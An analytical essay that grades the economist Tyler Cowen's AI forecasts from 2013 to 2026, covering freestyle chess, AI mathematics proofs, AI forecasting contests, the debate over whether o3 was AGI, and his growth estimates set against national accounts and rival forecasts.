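# Tyler Cowen's AI forecasts and their track record

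## What Cowen predicted and how the predictions can be checked

Tyler Cowen, born in 1962, is an American economist who teaches at George Mason University in Virginia and chairs its Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute. He has written the blog Marginal Revolution with the economist Alex Tabarrok since 2003. He has also written columns for the New York Times and Bloomberg, and hosts a podcast of long interviews. In 1977, at 15, he became New Jersey's youngest-ever chess champion (McBain, *Why the future will be unfair*, 2013).

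Cowen made his first substantial predictions about intelligent machines in *Average Is Over* (September 2013). He had argued in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that American growth had slowed since about 1973 because the country had used up its easy gains, such as free land, the great inventions of 1880 to 1940 and the return on schooling clever but uneducated children. In *Average Is Over*, he wrote that it was "likely that new technologies already emerging will lead us out" of the stagnation, and he considered machine intelligence the most important of these technologies.

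Cowen expected the gains to come from machine intelligence rather than a field like medicine because processors kept getting faster, with no end in sight, and software faced few regulators. He argued that a small team could write and release a program, whereas a new treatment needs the consent of many people who can refuse. He therefore expected the gains to arrive unevenly and pay to diverge, with good wages going to people whose skills complement computers and not to those who compete with them. His model for the successful worker came from freestyle chess, in which human players may consult computers during the game. Cowen also named globalization as a cause of the divide, which makes it harder to determine how much machines affected wages.

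### The list of February 2023

Almost ten years later Cowen went back to the book and drew up a list of its key predictions. The post, Marginal Revolution's *Predictions from Average is Over*, has fifteen items, which fall roughly into four groups:

- AI capabilities and science (six items). AI would become so much more powerful and general that it would amount to a major breakthrough within a foreseeable time. It would produce work too clever for people to evaluate, and would do science by routes that people cannot follow. Machine learning and its successors would take over economic research. Amateur science would revive with AI's help, and cheating with AI would become a major issue, first of all in chess.
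- Work and pay (five items). The rewards would go to people able and willing to work with AI. Marketing would matter more, as would management and "soft skills". Some workers would do the bare minimum, and many corporations would find that they could dismiss large numbers of people without losing any output.
- Education (two items). Effective online teaching would soon cost little or nothing, though Cowen left open how many people would want it. Good teachers would turn into something more like coaches and mentors, while AI supplied the information.
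- Land and ratings (two items). Land and natural resources would gain a lot of value because they stay scarce, and AI assessments of everything would become more important.

Cowen assessed the predictions in a single sentence, saying that not all of them had come true, but many had and others were close. He did not grade them one by one.

The list is weak evidence of foresight, even if every item is true. Cowen chose the items about three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made recent progress in AI obvious to the general public. The book has about 300 pages and contains many more than fifteen predictions, and anyone choosing among them then would tend to remember the ones that had started to look correct.

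The wording also changed. In 2013 Cowen said the progress of machines rested on "an integration of capabilities rather than on any one thing" that deserved to be called artificial intelligence, and he did not much mind whether people called the result AI, software or smartphones. In 2023 the first item on the list was the growing "power and generality" of AI, which describes ChatGPT well but fits the opening chapter only loosely. The list also uses "quiet quitting", a 2022 catchphrase for doing the bare minimum at work.

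The item about dismissals began mostly as an explanation of layoffs that had already happened. Michael Barone, reviewing the book for The Washington Examiner, reported Cowen's view that many of the people laid off after the 2008 financial crisis had been producing nothing of value, and that employers would not replace them. Ten years later, it had become a general forecast about corporations. The prediction about online education became less precise. In a newspaper essay adapted from the book, Cowen thought it likely that the world's best education, or close to it, would be online and free within five years, but in the list the timeframe is only "soon".

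Not all of Cowen's omissions make his record look better. He left out a passage from the opening chapter that describes computers as "on the verge" of understanding the whole of human natural language. By February 2023 that looked like one of the best predictions in the book, though it had taken years to look right. He also left out the forecast that the United States, Canada and Mexico would band together, invest in robots and dominate world manufacturing, which looks poor now that the United States has put tariffs on both neighbours in 2025.

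None of the fifteen items has a date or a probability. The Daily Beast remarked in 2013 on Cowen's "prophetic tone" and decisive use of the word "will". Without probabilities, readers can't tell a forecast Cowen held at 55% from one he held at 95%, so they can't check whether his confidence was about right.

### What readers took the book to predict in 2013

The reviews from the autumn of 2013 are a useful check, because their writers did not know how things would turn out. They agree closely on the central claim. The Economist described an elite of 10-15% of Americans who would master the new technology and grow rich from it, while others faced stagnant or falling wages. McBain, The Daily Beast and a syndicated column in Truthdig reported the same. Cowen said much the same in an NPR interview, predicting "a thinning out of the middle class" and a country that would talk about the 15 percent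 instead of the one percent.

Commentators disagreed about whether Cowen's forecast was bad news. The Truthdig columnist found it "scary stuff". The American Interest said gloomy readers had missed the point, since Cowen also expected ability to count for more and family status for less, with cheap online courses giving outsiders a way in. The reviewer in Brookings' *Not Afraid of Tyler Cowen?* doubted that part, arguing that winners and losers would live apart and share few institutions, which would cut the losers off from useful contacts. Cowen told McBain that his picture of the future had "both utopian and dystopian elements". He may well be right, but such a mixed forecast makes it harder to say what would have proved the book wrong.

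The 2023 list includes an item about rewards going to people who can work with AI, but no item mentions stagnant or falling wages for most Americans. Almost every reviewer led with that claim, and it gave the book its title.

Two more prominent claims are missing from the list. One is Cowen's prediction that the left-behind would not revolt, partly because an ageing population would be conservative. The Economist thought this too optimistic and warned that unhappy voters would fall prey to demagogues. The other is that economic growth would pick up. Cowen only mentions, at the end of the post, that the book's subtitle is *Powering America Beyond the Age of the Great Stagnation*.

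### The later forecasts

From 2023 onward Cowen's statements are easier to test. They have dates, and some have numbers.

- August 2023, growth. Advanced AI would raise annual US growth by between a quarter and half of a percentage point. (Growth that goes from 2% to 2.5% a year has risen by half a percentage point.) Cowen called this a best guess and stressed the word "guess" in a Bloomberg column, which Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023) excerpts.
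- February 2025, growth. The estimate settled at the upper end of that range, half a percentage point a year, in Cowen's *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025). It was still "very much a guess".
- April 2025, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. When OpenAI released its model o3, Cowen wrote "I think it is AGI, seriously" in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025). Cowen gave no definition there, and added that securities prices would not move significantly.
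- 2025, AI as a forecaster. The question is how well AI systems predict events, which forecasting contests can test.
- May 2026, growth again. At a conference in New York on 21 May, Cowen had growth going from about 2% to about 2.5%, according to the description of the talk in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). What held the figure down was "human bottlenecks", Cowen's term for the people, rules and institutions that limit what better AI can add to output.
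- May 2026, jobs. "AI will not bring mass unemployment," Cowen said, as Lichtenberg reported in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (2026). In the New York talk Cowen did expect radical changes to jobs and status, with new work in running experiments and gathering data for AI.

### Five verdicts and the rules for them

A forecast can earn one of five verdicts:

- Held up: the thing happened, at about the size and by about the time that Cowen gave, if Cowen gave either.
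- Partly held up: one part happened, and another part did not or is impossible to grade.
- Failed: the date passed without the event, or matters went clearly the other way.
- Too early to judge: the claim is clear enough to test, but its time has not run out or the data do not yet exist.
- Too vague to judge: reasonable people could look at the same facts and disagree about whether the forecast came true.

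Cowen's predictions are judged by their original wording, so where his 2013 text differs from the 2023 summary, the 2013 text counts. This can also favour Cowen, since it would be unfair to treat a number he called a guess as a firm prediction.

Undated forecasts need more care because events can confirm them but hardly ever refute them. Cowen wrote in 2013 that machines' cold-blooded critiques of people might erode the positive illusions that get us through everyday life, "not this year or next year, but most likely within our lifetimes". If this has not happened by 2040, the forecast will still not have been proved wrong. Such forecasts can only gain successes over time, so a simple count of hits will eventually make almost any forecaster look good.

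How much credit Cowen deserves also depends on what other informed people expected. Growing income inequality in the United States was already well known in 2013. The Brookings reviewer pointed out that about 60% of the jobs lost in the recession had been mid-wage, while 73% of those added since were low-wage. The Economist noted that President Obama was already telling audiences how technology had reduced the number of travel agents and bank clerks. Correctly forecasting that inequality would keep growing therefore does not set Cowen apart from many others. He deserves more credit for correct predictions that well-informed contemporaries disputed, and the reviews help identify those.

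Even if a trend goes the way Cowen expected, that does not show that machines caused it. Matthew Yglesias, in Slate's *Average Is Over—if We Want It to Be* (2013), observed that Cowen had blamed stagnant living standards on slow technological progress in one book and expected more of the same from fast progress in the next. Yglesias concluded that technology was not the cause in either case, and that Cowen's real forecast was political, namely that a narrow elite would block the reforms that could spread the gains. The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *Wealth, Not Robots, Makes Us Lazy*, accepted most of Cowen's trends but attributed them to rising wealth rather than automation.

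### An easy case: "AI assessments of everything"

The ninth item on the 2023 list, "AI assessments of everything will rise in importance", should be easy to grade, and its direction is right. By 2026 employers routinely use software to rank job applicants, and language models mark essays, review code and score the output of other language models.

The sentence commits Cowen to little else. "Importance" has no unit, and "everything" cannot be literal. The sentence would still be true if AI assessment had spread only to credit and chess. Predicting the direction was not very daring either, since The Economist reported in 2013 that 60% of employers already checked job candidates' credit ratings.

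Cowen's claims in 2013 were bolder. "Everything will have a Yelp review," he told NPR. He predicted that workers would have something like credit scores, based on how many jobs they had held, whether anybody had sued them, and even their traffic tickets. Doctors would have ratings, and so would patients who did not take their medicine. Employers would measure each worker's value with "a sometimes oppressive precision", a phrase from the book quoted in the Brookings review. People in business negotiations might get live reports on who was probably lying.

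Cowen's claim that assessments of workers would be precise is much stronger than his claim that they would be important, and Hanson, an informed critic, disputed it. Hanson argued that individual performance was getting harder to measure because people work in ever larger and more coordinated organizations. For example, everybody could see who had done what when a small team made a video game, but nobody can when the team has hundreds of people. Wider use of AI scores would not refute Hanson's argument, because an employer can rely heavily on a score that measures a worker's value badly. Settling the dispute would require knowing how closely such scores match what workers contribute, and Cowen did not say how accurate the scores would have to be for his prediction to count as correct.

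Cowen's forecast has partly held up. AI assessment has spread, as he expected, but the claim about precision is too vague to grade. Live lie detection is not a normal part of business meetings in 2026, but that does not count as a failure because Cowen set no date for it.

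## Forecasts about AI capabilities, checked against contests, benchmarks and research results

### Freestyle chess

Cowen's evidence that people and machines play best together came from a series of online freestyle chess tournaments that began in 2005. Human-computer teams in these events are called centaurs. The book describes ZackS, the winner of the first tournament, a team of two amateurs from New Hampshire with ratings of 1,685 and 1,395, too low to stand out at a local club. In the final they beat a Russian grandmaster and his strong partner, who were also using computers. Their skill was in weighing the advice of several programs. In passages that New Savanna quotes, Cowen wrote that the top freestyle games were probably "the greatest heights chess has reached", and that neither people nor machines could readily evaluate them.

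In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, tested how good the games were. His earlier work had judged them with the program Rybka 3, which was a weakness because many of the teams had used older versions of Rybka. He therefore redid the analysis with Stockfish 4, released in August 2013, and compared 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 with 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. He ranked them all in three ways: how often the player chose Stockfish's top-rated move, how much the average move lost by Stockfish's evaluation, and that same loss scaled to allow for lopsided positions, in which players make bigger errors. Cowen had seen similar rankings while he was writing the book.

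Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places for matching Stockfish's moves, but slightly less than half of the top places on the two error measures. This supports a weaker claim than Cowen's, since a team that consults several programs and plays the move most of them recommend may agree with a later program very often and still occasionally make a serious mistake. The comparison is a little unfair to the teams, though, because the best computer-only results came from test matches with longer thinking times. It is also circular, because if the teams really did play more deeply than any machine could evaluate, Stockfish would count some of their best moves as errors. Regan replied that a net can still show which water has more particles in it, even if most slip through.

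A bigger problem is that the data end in 2008, five years before the book came out, and chess programs kept improving. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that the human partner soon became a liability. He estimates that the centaur era lasted barely a decade in chess and a year at best in Go, and says Cowen should have foreseen this before offering centaurs as a reassuring picture of future work.

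There is little later evidence because the big sponsored tournaments ended. Correspondence chess is the nearest substitute, since its players may consult programs and have days for each move. Nearly all games in its recent world championship finals have been draws. This suggests a human partner now adds very little, although it does not show that the human makes the computer worse.

In November 2013, two months after his book was published, Cowen wrote on Marginal Revolution that the human advantage in freestyle chess might soon end, and that the book had already raised the possibility. His claim about the quality of freestyle play held up on matching moves but not on errors. Bill Benzon, who writes New Savanna, objected to using chess as a model for jobs because chess is a finite game with crisp rules, whereas most work is open-ended. That makes both the rise and the decline of human-computer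 chess teams poor guides to employment. Gwern replied to this kind of defence that Cowen should not then have generalized from chess while the lesson was pleasant.

### Science that people cannot follow

In 2013, Cowen wrote that intelligent machines would become formidable researchers "one day soon." People would go from directing computers to interpreting their findings, and would end up as the "handmaiden" of research. He imagined a machine producing a theory of cosmology that even the best scientists would only partly understand. The theory would make good predictions, and a second machine could check them.

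About six years after the book came out, Benzon was "bemused and skeptical". He found no argument in the book beyond the observation that computers kept getting smarter, and he asked how a cosmologist who understood neither machine could tell a valid theory from impressive nonsense.

Cowen was right that machines would become formidable researchers, though he said "soon" and it took thirteen years. At least one careful reader had disputed the prediction. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, and described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz reported that month. This is close to the change of roles in Cowen's chapter.

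The claim that people would be unable to follow the results combines two questions, whether they can follow a proof and whether they can verify it. The Riemann proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check step by step. That is 340,000 pages at 50 lines a page, which nobody is going to read. Yet the Lean community certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks. People can trust it without following the argument if they make sure that the final statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, that the proof assumes nothing extra, and that the checking program works. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran outside checks that confirmed both the original proof and a 76,000-line version posted on 25 November. The proof had shrunk by a factor of more than 200 in five days, but the shorter version is still about 1,500 pages of formal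 code, which hardly anyone will read from end to end.

So people may still be able to verify a proof that they cannot read, which gives Benzon's question a good answer in mathematics. The answer is weaker in cosmology, where no program can certify a theory and several theories may fit the same observations. No machine has yet produced the kind of cosmological theory that Cowen described.

Some of the AI results are short enough for a specialist to follow on paper. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had failed for decades to solve. The question, in its standard form, is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (roughly, every well-behaved infinite matrix) maps some smaller closed part of the space, other than zero, into itself. The paper constructs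 an operator that does not. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to a December report in *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*.

A contest in October gives a broader sample. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems and 24 hours each, with no human help. Thirty experts then met for two days to grade the answers. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine problems, and at least one system solved each problem. Although the experts complained about the writing and gave a third of ProofCouncil's answers negative average scores for exposition, they could tell which proofs were correct. But the organizers had picked problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages, so the contest could not have produced anything like the Riemann proof.

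Cowen's prediction that people would be unable to understand machine science has partly held up. Machines do produce work too long for anyone to read, but people have still managed to evaluate it, at least in mathematics.

Mathematicians were already worried about understanding before the Riemann proof appeared. In September 2026 Terence Tao and many other prominent mathematicians signed a statement arguing that AI's effect on their field would depend largely on the people who control the technology. Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, thought it would depend more on how well mathematicians adapted. He pointed out that the profession is free to give jobs and status to people who develop an understanding of theorems that AI has already proved. He also thought AI might learn to produce and teach such understanding. In his view, mathematicians might not enjoy being "handmaidens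 of the AIs", his word from 2013, but they would have to get used to it.

He may be right about what the profession could do, but the argument leaves out the possibility that universities and funders, who decide who gets paid, won't want to pay for explanations of settled theorems. Cowen forecasts that funding for mathematics and interest in it will both rise considerably, at least in the medium term. It is too early to judge that forecast.

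The same post bears on a prediction from Cowen's 2023 list, that machine learning and its successors would take over economic research. He wrote that in "some near future" fewer economists might carry the basic ideas of their subject in their heads, because they could get the right answer from an AI at the press of a button. He found this disturbing and admitted that much of his own status rested on a particular way of thinking about economics, but he still expected enormous benefits for the science. By his own account, the takeover had not happened by September 2026, and it is too early to judge the prediction.

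The forecast of a revival in amateur science is also too early to judge. The best argument for it is the low cost of AI tools. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, used directly, solved seven of the First Proof problems for a total of $36, which plenty of hobbyists could afford. ProofCouncil, which is built on the same model, solved nine but cost $1,888, and the organizers worried that access to computing power might become a barrier to basic research. Even if the tools are cheap, confirming a revival would require a count of discoveries by people outside universities and companies. The most famous result of the year came from a professional at an AI company.

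### AI against the best human forecasters

In July 2024 Cowen returned to the centaur, the pairing of human and AI, but this time the human only answered the AI's questions. On his podcast he asked the election forecaster Nate Silver how long it would be before an AI could question Silver for half an hour, make the prediction itself and send him "off to pasture". Silver thought elections were an oddly hard case. Cowen then asked about an AI as good as one of the superforecasters, the unusually accurate forecasters made famous by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Cowen guessed three to four years, "closer to three, maybe even two", and Silver said 15 or 20 (Conversations with Tyler, *Nate Silver on Risk-takers, Politicians, and Poker Players (Ep. 219)*, 2024).

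Cowen and Silver came back to the question a year later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Life’s Mixed Strategies (Ep. 251)*, where Cowen misremembered both old forecasts. He recalled his own as two to three years, and now predicted one to two. He recalled Silver's as at least 10 to 15, and Silver replied that this was probably still about right. Cowen also remembered predicting that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad within a year, which it had just done. In 2024 he had actually passed on a forecast by someone working on the problem, with the warning that it could be wrong, and said he would take it seriously.

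The July 2025 forecast is the stricter of Cowen's two, and its deadline is July 2027. The main test is ForecastBench, a contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute in which AI systems are given 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half the questions come from data series, such as whether an inflation measure will rise by a certain date, and half from prediction markets and similar platforms. Each answer is a probability, and its Brier score is the square of its distance from the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Because forecasters have answered different questions, the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty.

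In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). Models were improving by about 0.016 a year. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger extended that trend linearly and projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. They judged Cowen's forecast closer to correct than Silver's.

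AI systems reached parity with superforecasters a little early. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines the forecasts of several models. Cowen also said in July 2025 that his intuition was that a five-page prompt written by five superforecasters would be enough to bring GPT-5, then about to come out, up to their level. That looks too optimistic, given how much engineering the Cassi AI system uses.

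Good Judgment, which sells the superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, disputed the result in *Not So Fast*. It pointed out that the human scores came from a single round in July 2024, in which the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. It also suspected the AI systems of copying market prices, which is reasonable, because Bastani and colleagues had found that GPT-4.5 did almost exactly this when its prompt included the prices. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, looked at all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August and found none that demonstrably beat the market price it was given. The superforecasters' median did not beat it either, so the market questions are a weak test of anyone's independent judgement.

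The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of the old baseline by collecting fresh human forecasts. It regularly pits ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. The bots' score relative to the professionals, where zero means a tie, was -20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, -1.25 in spring 2026 and -0.26 in summer 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, notes that the last gap is far from statistically significant. Humans still took the top four individual places, but four of the ten professionals finished outside the top ten, behind several bots.

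Cowen's bar in 2024 was an AI as good as "one of" the superforecasters, but ForecastBench compares AI with their median forecast, which is usually harder to beat than a single member's. Some former doubters also now rate AI forecasting more highly. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans. His *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) puts them close to human level, with bots in five of the top ten places in that summer's open Metaculus tournament.

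Cowen's forecast has held up for the short yes-or-no questions that these contests use, and Silver's has not. Cowen deserves credit because he gave a date, and an expert in the field thought he was wrong by a decade. The institute planned a new round with the superforecasters for autumn 2026, which could still show that they have improved too. There are also kinds of forecasting that nobody has tested properly. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, but he gives conditional questions as an example of an untested kind, such as how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash.

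### Was o3 AGI?

In April 2025, Cowen said that OpenAI's model o3 was AGI. This claim is harder to grade because he declined to define the term. He dismissed benchmarks as "blah blah blah" and wrote on Marginal Revolution that AGI might be like pornography: "I know it when I see it." He suggested that readers ask o3 lots of questions, then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be.

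Cowen gave examples in a follow-up post on Marginal Revolution, *A note on o3 and AGI* (2025). He had asked o3 why the painter David Burliuk's early works cost more than his late ones, and how Trump's trade policy would affect Knoxville, Tennessee. He thought o3 beat human experts on such questions, and he had talked to the person at the centre of the Burliuk market. He conceded that o3 made mistakes and that people could get it to fail on quite simple questions, and he did not mind if others refused to call it AGI.

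The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected Cowen's claim that o3 was AGI. In *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, he complained that Cowen had ignored the definitions of the people who coined the term, who roughly meant a system that can do anything cognitive a human can. By that standard o3 was not AGI. One tester found that it got only about 87% of a set of simple additions right. A forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, treated that score as conclusive proof against Cowen. The benchmark consists of puzzles meant to test how well a system handles new problems.

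These failures rule out AGI only if AGI has to do everything that people can do. If it has to match people on most intellectual tasks, a system can fail at some easy ones and still qualify, but someone has to decide which tasks count and how much. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, said he did not know whether o3 was AGI, but that "Jagged AGI" was a fair name for a system that is superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others (quoted in Willison, 2025). Other definitions don't depend on intellectual ability. New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025) mentions an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that ties AGI to $100 billion in profit.

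Marcus's better objection is that Cowen never explained why o3 met the bar when earlier models had not. Cowen did offer something like a definition three months later. According to a summary in TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2025), he said AGI in the original sense was a system that passes the Turing test (in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation) and matches experts on intellectual tasks. But he was not firmly committed to the label. That same month he told Silver "You could say it's not AGI" about GPT-5, which was still unreleased and presumably stronger than o3.

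Cowen's statement about o3 is more a choice of definition than a forecast, and it is too vague to judge. He wrote in the same post that AGI, however anyone defines it, is "not much of a social event per se", because people will take a long time to learn to use it properly. People who disagreed about whether o3 was AGI could therefore have expected the same things to happen next.

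## The growth forecast, checked against economic models, national accounts and market prices

Cowen is optimistic about what AI systems can do, so he disagrees with Silicon Valley mostly about their effect on the economy. His forecast that AI will add about half a percentage point to annual economic growth hardly changed between August 2023 and May 2026, even though AI progressed quickly in that period. This is consistent with his view that the obstacles to growth are mostly outside the AI, but it also means that better models give him little reason to revise the forecast.

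An extra half a percentage point of annual growth is easy to underrate. In the 2023 column that Marginal Revolution excerpts, Cowen started from US income of about $80,000 per person. Growth of 2.5% instead of 2% adds only $400 to that in the first year. After 50 years, income per person would be 80,000 × 1.025^50, or about $275,000, compared with 80,000 × 1.02^50, or about $215,000, at 2% growth.

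Cowen based the half point on historical comparisons rather than a model. In 2023 he noted that British growth was only about 0.6% a year from 1760 to 1780, early in the Industrial Revolution, and about 2.4% in its strongest period, from 1831 to 1873. He also noted that the United States grew faster in the 1960s than it has recently, even though Korea, China and India have since brought a huge number of clever people into the world economy. This second comparison is weak, because American growth might have slowed even more without those people. Cowen gave a more direct precedent in an interview with Joel Hellermark of the AI company Sana, saying that better software and inventory management raised US productivity growth by about half a point between 1995 and 1998. The acceleration was closer to a full point over the whole second half of the 1990s, so the same precedent could support a higher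 forecast.

### The case for a slow take-off

Cowen set out his full argument in February 2025, starting from cost disease, the economist William Baumol's observation that sectors with slow productivity growth take up a growing share of spending. As factories become more efficient, their goods get cheaper, while schools must pay higher wages for much the same hour of teaching. Cowen expects government, universities, healthcare and nonprofits to adopt AI slowly. In May 2026 he estimated that they make up 40% to 50% of US GDP, as Lichtenberg reported.

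A slow half of the economy isn't enough to explain Cowen's forecast. If half of GDP gained nothing from AI, the other half would have to grow one percentage point faster to add half a point to overall growth. If it grew six points faster, overall growth would at first rise by three points. Cowen therefore also has to explain why AI would add only modestly to growth in the faster half, or why that half's share of spending would quickly shrink.

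One such reason is human bottlenecks. Even if AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new drugs still depends on how many the Food and Drug Administration can approve. Cowen also lists slow adopters, employees who hate AI, and energy shortages. He told The Economist that these bottlenecks matter more as AI gets stronger, in a comment quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*.

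Cowen then extends the point with the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Cowen's version, the worst performer sets the output of the whole team, and where people work with AI, the worst performer will soon be a person. Kremer's original model multiplies the quality of all the steps together. If a job has ten steps and each goes right 90% of the time, all ten go right about 35% of the time. If AI makes nine of them perfect, the success rate rises to 90%, and no further improvement in the AI can raise it. This supports Cowen's claim that an even smarter model would add little, but the first round of gains in the example more than doubles the success rate. The employer also has a strong reason to automate the tenth step.

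Cowen also expects AI to spread faster than electricity, which took up to forty years, but more slowly than its builders think. Early evidence on adoption fits this forecast. Nick Bloom and coauthors surveyed 6,000 executives and found that about 70% of firms use AI, but that executives who use it average only 1.5 hours a week, according to a summary from Princeton (2026).

Growth has stayed close to 2% through wars, depressions and great inventions. Cowen admits he can't explain this, and says that anybody else who can't should distrust forecasts far from 2%. This is a good argument against forecasts of 20% growth. But if electricity and computers left the trend at about 2%, AI might add nothing to it either, and Cowen's forecast that AI will add half a percentage point also departs from the pattern.

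The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz responded to many of these arguments, which Cowen had made in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, recorded in late 2024. Mowshowitz accused Cowen of a "lump of intelligence" fallacy, by analogy with the mistaken belief that the amount of work is fixed. He accepted that energy could be a bottleneck, but thought an economy would have to grow a lot first. He also argued that Cowen's own expectations for AI implied more than half a percentage point of extra growth.

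Patel compared AI to a larger population, suggesting that a large increase in the number of people would surely raise economic growth. Cowen replied that this relied too much on one factor, since populations had often grown without much innovation. His historical point is fair, but a company can copy an AI model at once, whereas a country needs decades to raise and educate new workers. Mowshowitz could make sense of the discussion only by assuming that AI would not advance very far. Cowen rejected that reading in February 2025, when he wrote that none of his views rested on pessimism about the models.

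### Rival forecasts

Economists' and AI executives' growth forecasts differ by a factor of more than a hundred, partly because they measure different things. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that added labour and capital do not explain. Firms usually invest more when TFP rises, so in standard growth models a TFP gain eventually raises GDP by about 1.5 times as much.

The forecasts in the table come mostly from Cunningham's compendium, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), and the Princeton summary. Three newer ones come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger et al., 2026), a large survey; *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), by the economists Moll and Imas; and a speech by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, covered in International Business Times' *Anthropic Co-Founder Claims AI Could Add Trillions To U.S. GDP* (2026).

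| Forecaster | What the number measures | Annual figure |
|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu, MIT | Addition to TFP | About 0.05 points (0.5% over a decade) |
| Cowen | Addition to GDP growth | 0.5 points |
| Median in the survey by Karger and colleagues | GDP growth | 2.5% |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | Addition to growth | 1.5 points |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) | Addition to growth | 2.8 points |
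| Moll and Imas | GDP growth over 10–15 years | 4–5% |
| Jack Clark | GDP growth to 2030 | About 10% ($30 trillion to $44 trillion) |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | GDP growth | 10–20% |

The median growth forecast in a survey by Karger and colleagues exactly matches Cowen's number. It was 2.5% in every group surveyed: academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. A typical medium-run baseline is 2.0%. Cowen called the results the best estimates available for some time in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026).

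But the survey also asked about a world in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this a 14% chance, and the growth forecast in that case was 3.5%. This is arguably the fairer comparison, because Cowen says he shares the AI industry's optimism about capabilities, and it puts him one percentage point below the experts. However, disagreement about capabilities accounted for only 5.2% of the variance in the forecasts. Most of the disagreement was about how a given level of AI would affect the economy, as Cowen has always maintained.

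Moll and Imas share Cowen's scepticism about explosive growth. They argue that it requires five things at once: fast automation across the whole economy, continued high spending on whatever gets automated, enough buyers and investment, no destructive AI cyber incidents, and AI-automated research that makes technology advance explosively. They have also bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% every year through 2033.

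Even so, their baseline is growth of 4–5% a year, which they are careful not to call a forecast. They recommend thinking about how rich a country will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Doubling output in that time takes 4.7% a year, and multiplying it by ten takes 16.6%. Cowen's forecast of 2.5% growth would make the economy 45% larger after 15 years, compared with 35% at 2% growth. Bottlenecks are a good reason to doubt 15% growth, but they don't settle whether to expect 2.5% or 4.5%.

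### Growth and productivity since 2025

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the national accounts in the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Growth over the last four quarters averaged only about 2.2%. It was 0.2% at the end of 2025, as the chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows.

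BEA's revisions alone are larger than the effect Cowen predicts. It raised its third-quarter figure by 0.9 points within a month, from 3.4% to 4.3%. It has also raised its second-quarter figure, from 1.5% in the second estimate to 2.2% now.

Productivity is a closer test of AI's effect. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but by 2.1% over the full year, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The longer comparison looks better for AI, as Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) found in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* that output per hour has risen notably above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022. But reading such data too optimistically could lead to serious policy mistakes, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom,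 and the Cost of Misreading the Data*.

Most researchers who have tried to measure AI's contribution to the pickup in productivity growth have found little. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that the pickup mostly came before generative AI spread. Çakır Melek and Miller found that a few industries account for most of the pickup. Industries that use more AI had faster productivity growth, but this explained little of the overall change. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, reports that a St. Louis Fed study of nearly 490,000 corporate earnings calls also found no aggregate gains from AI yet. The researchers considered the delay normal for a new technology.

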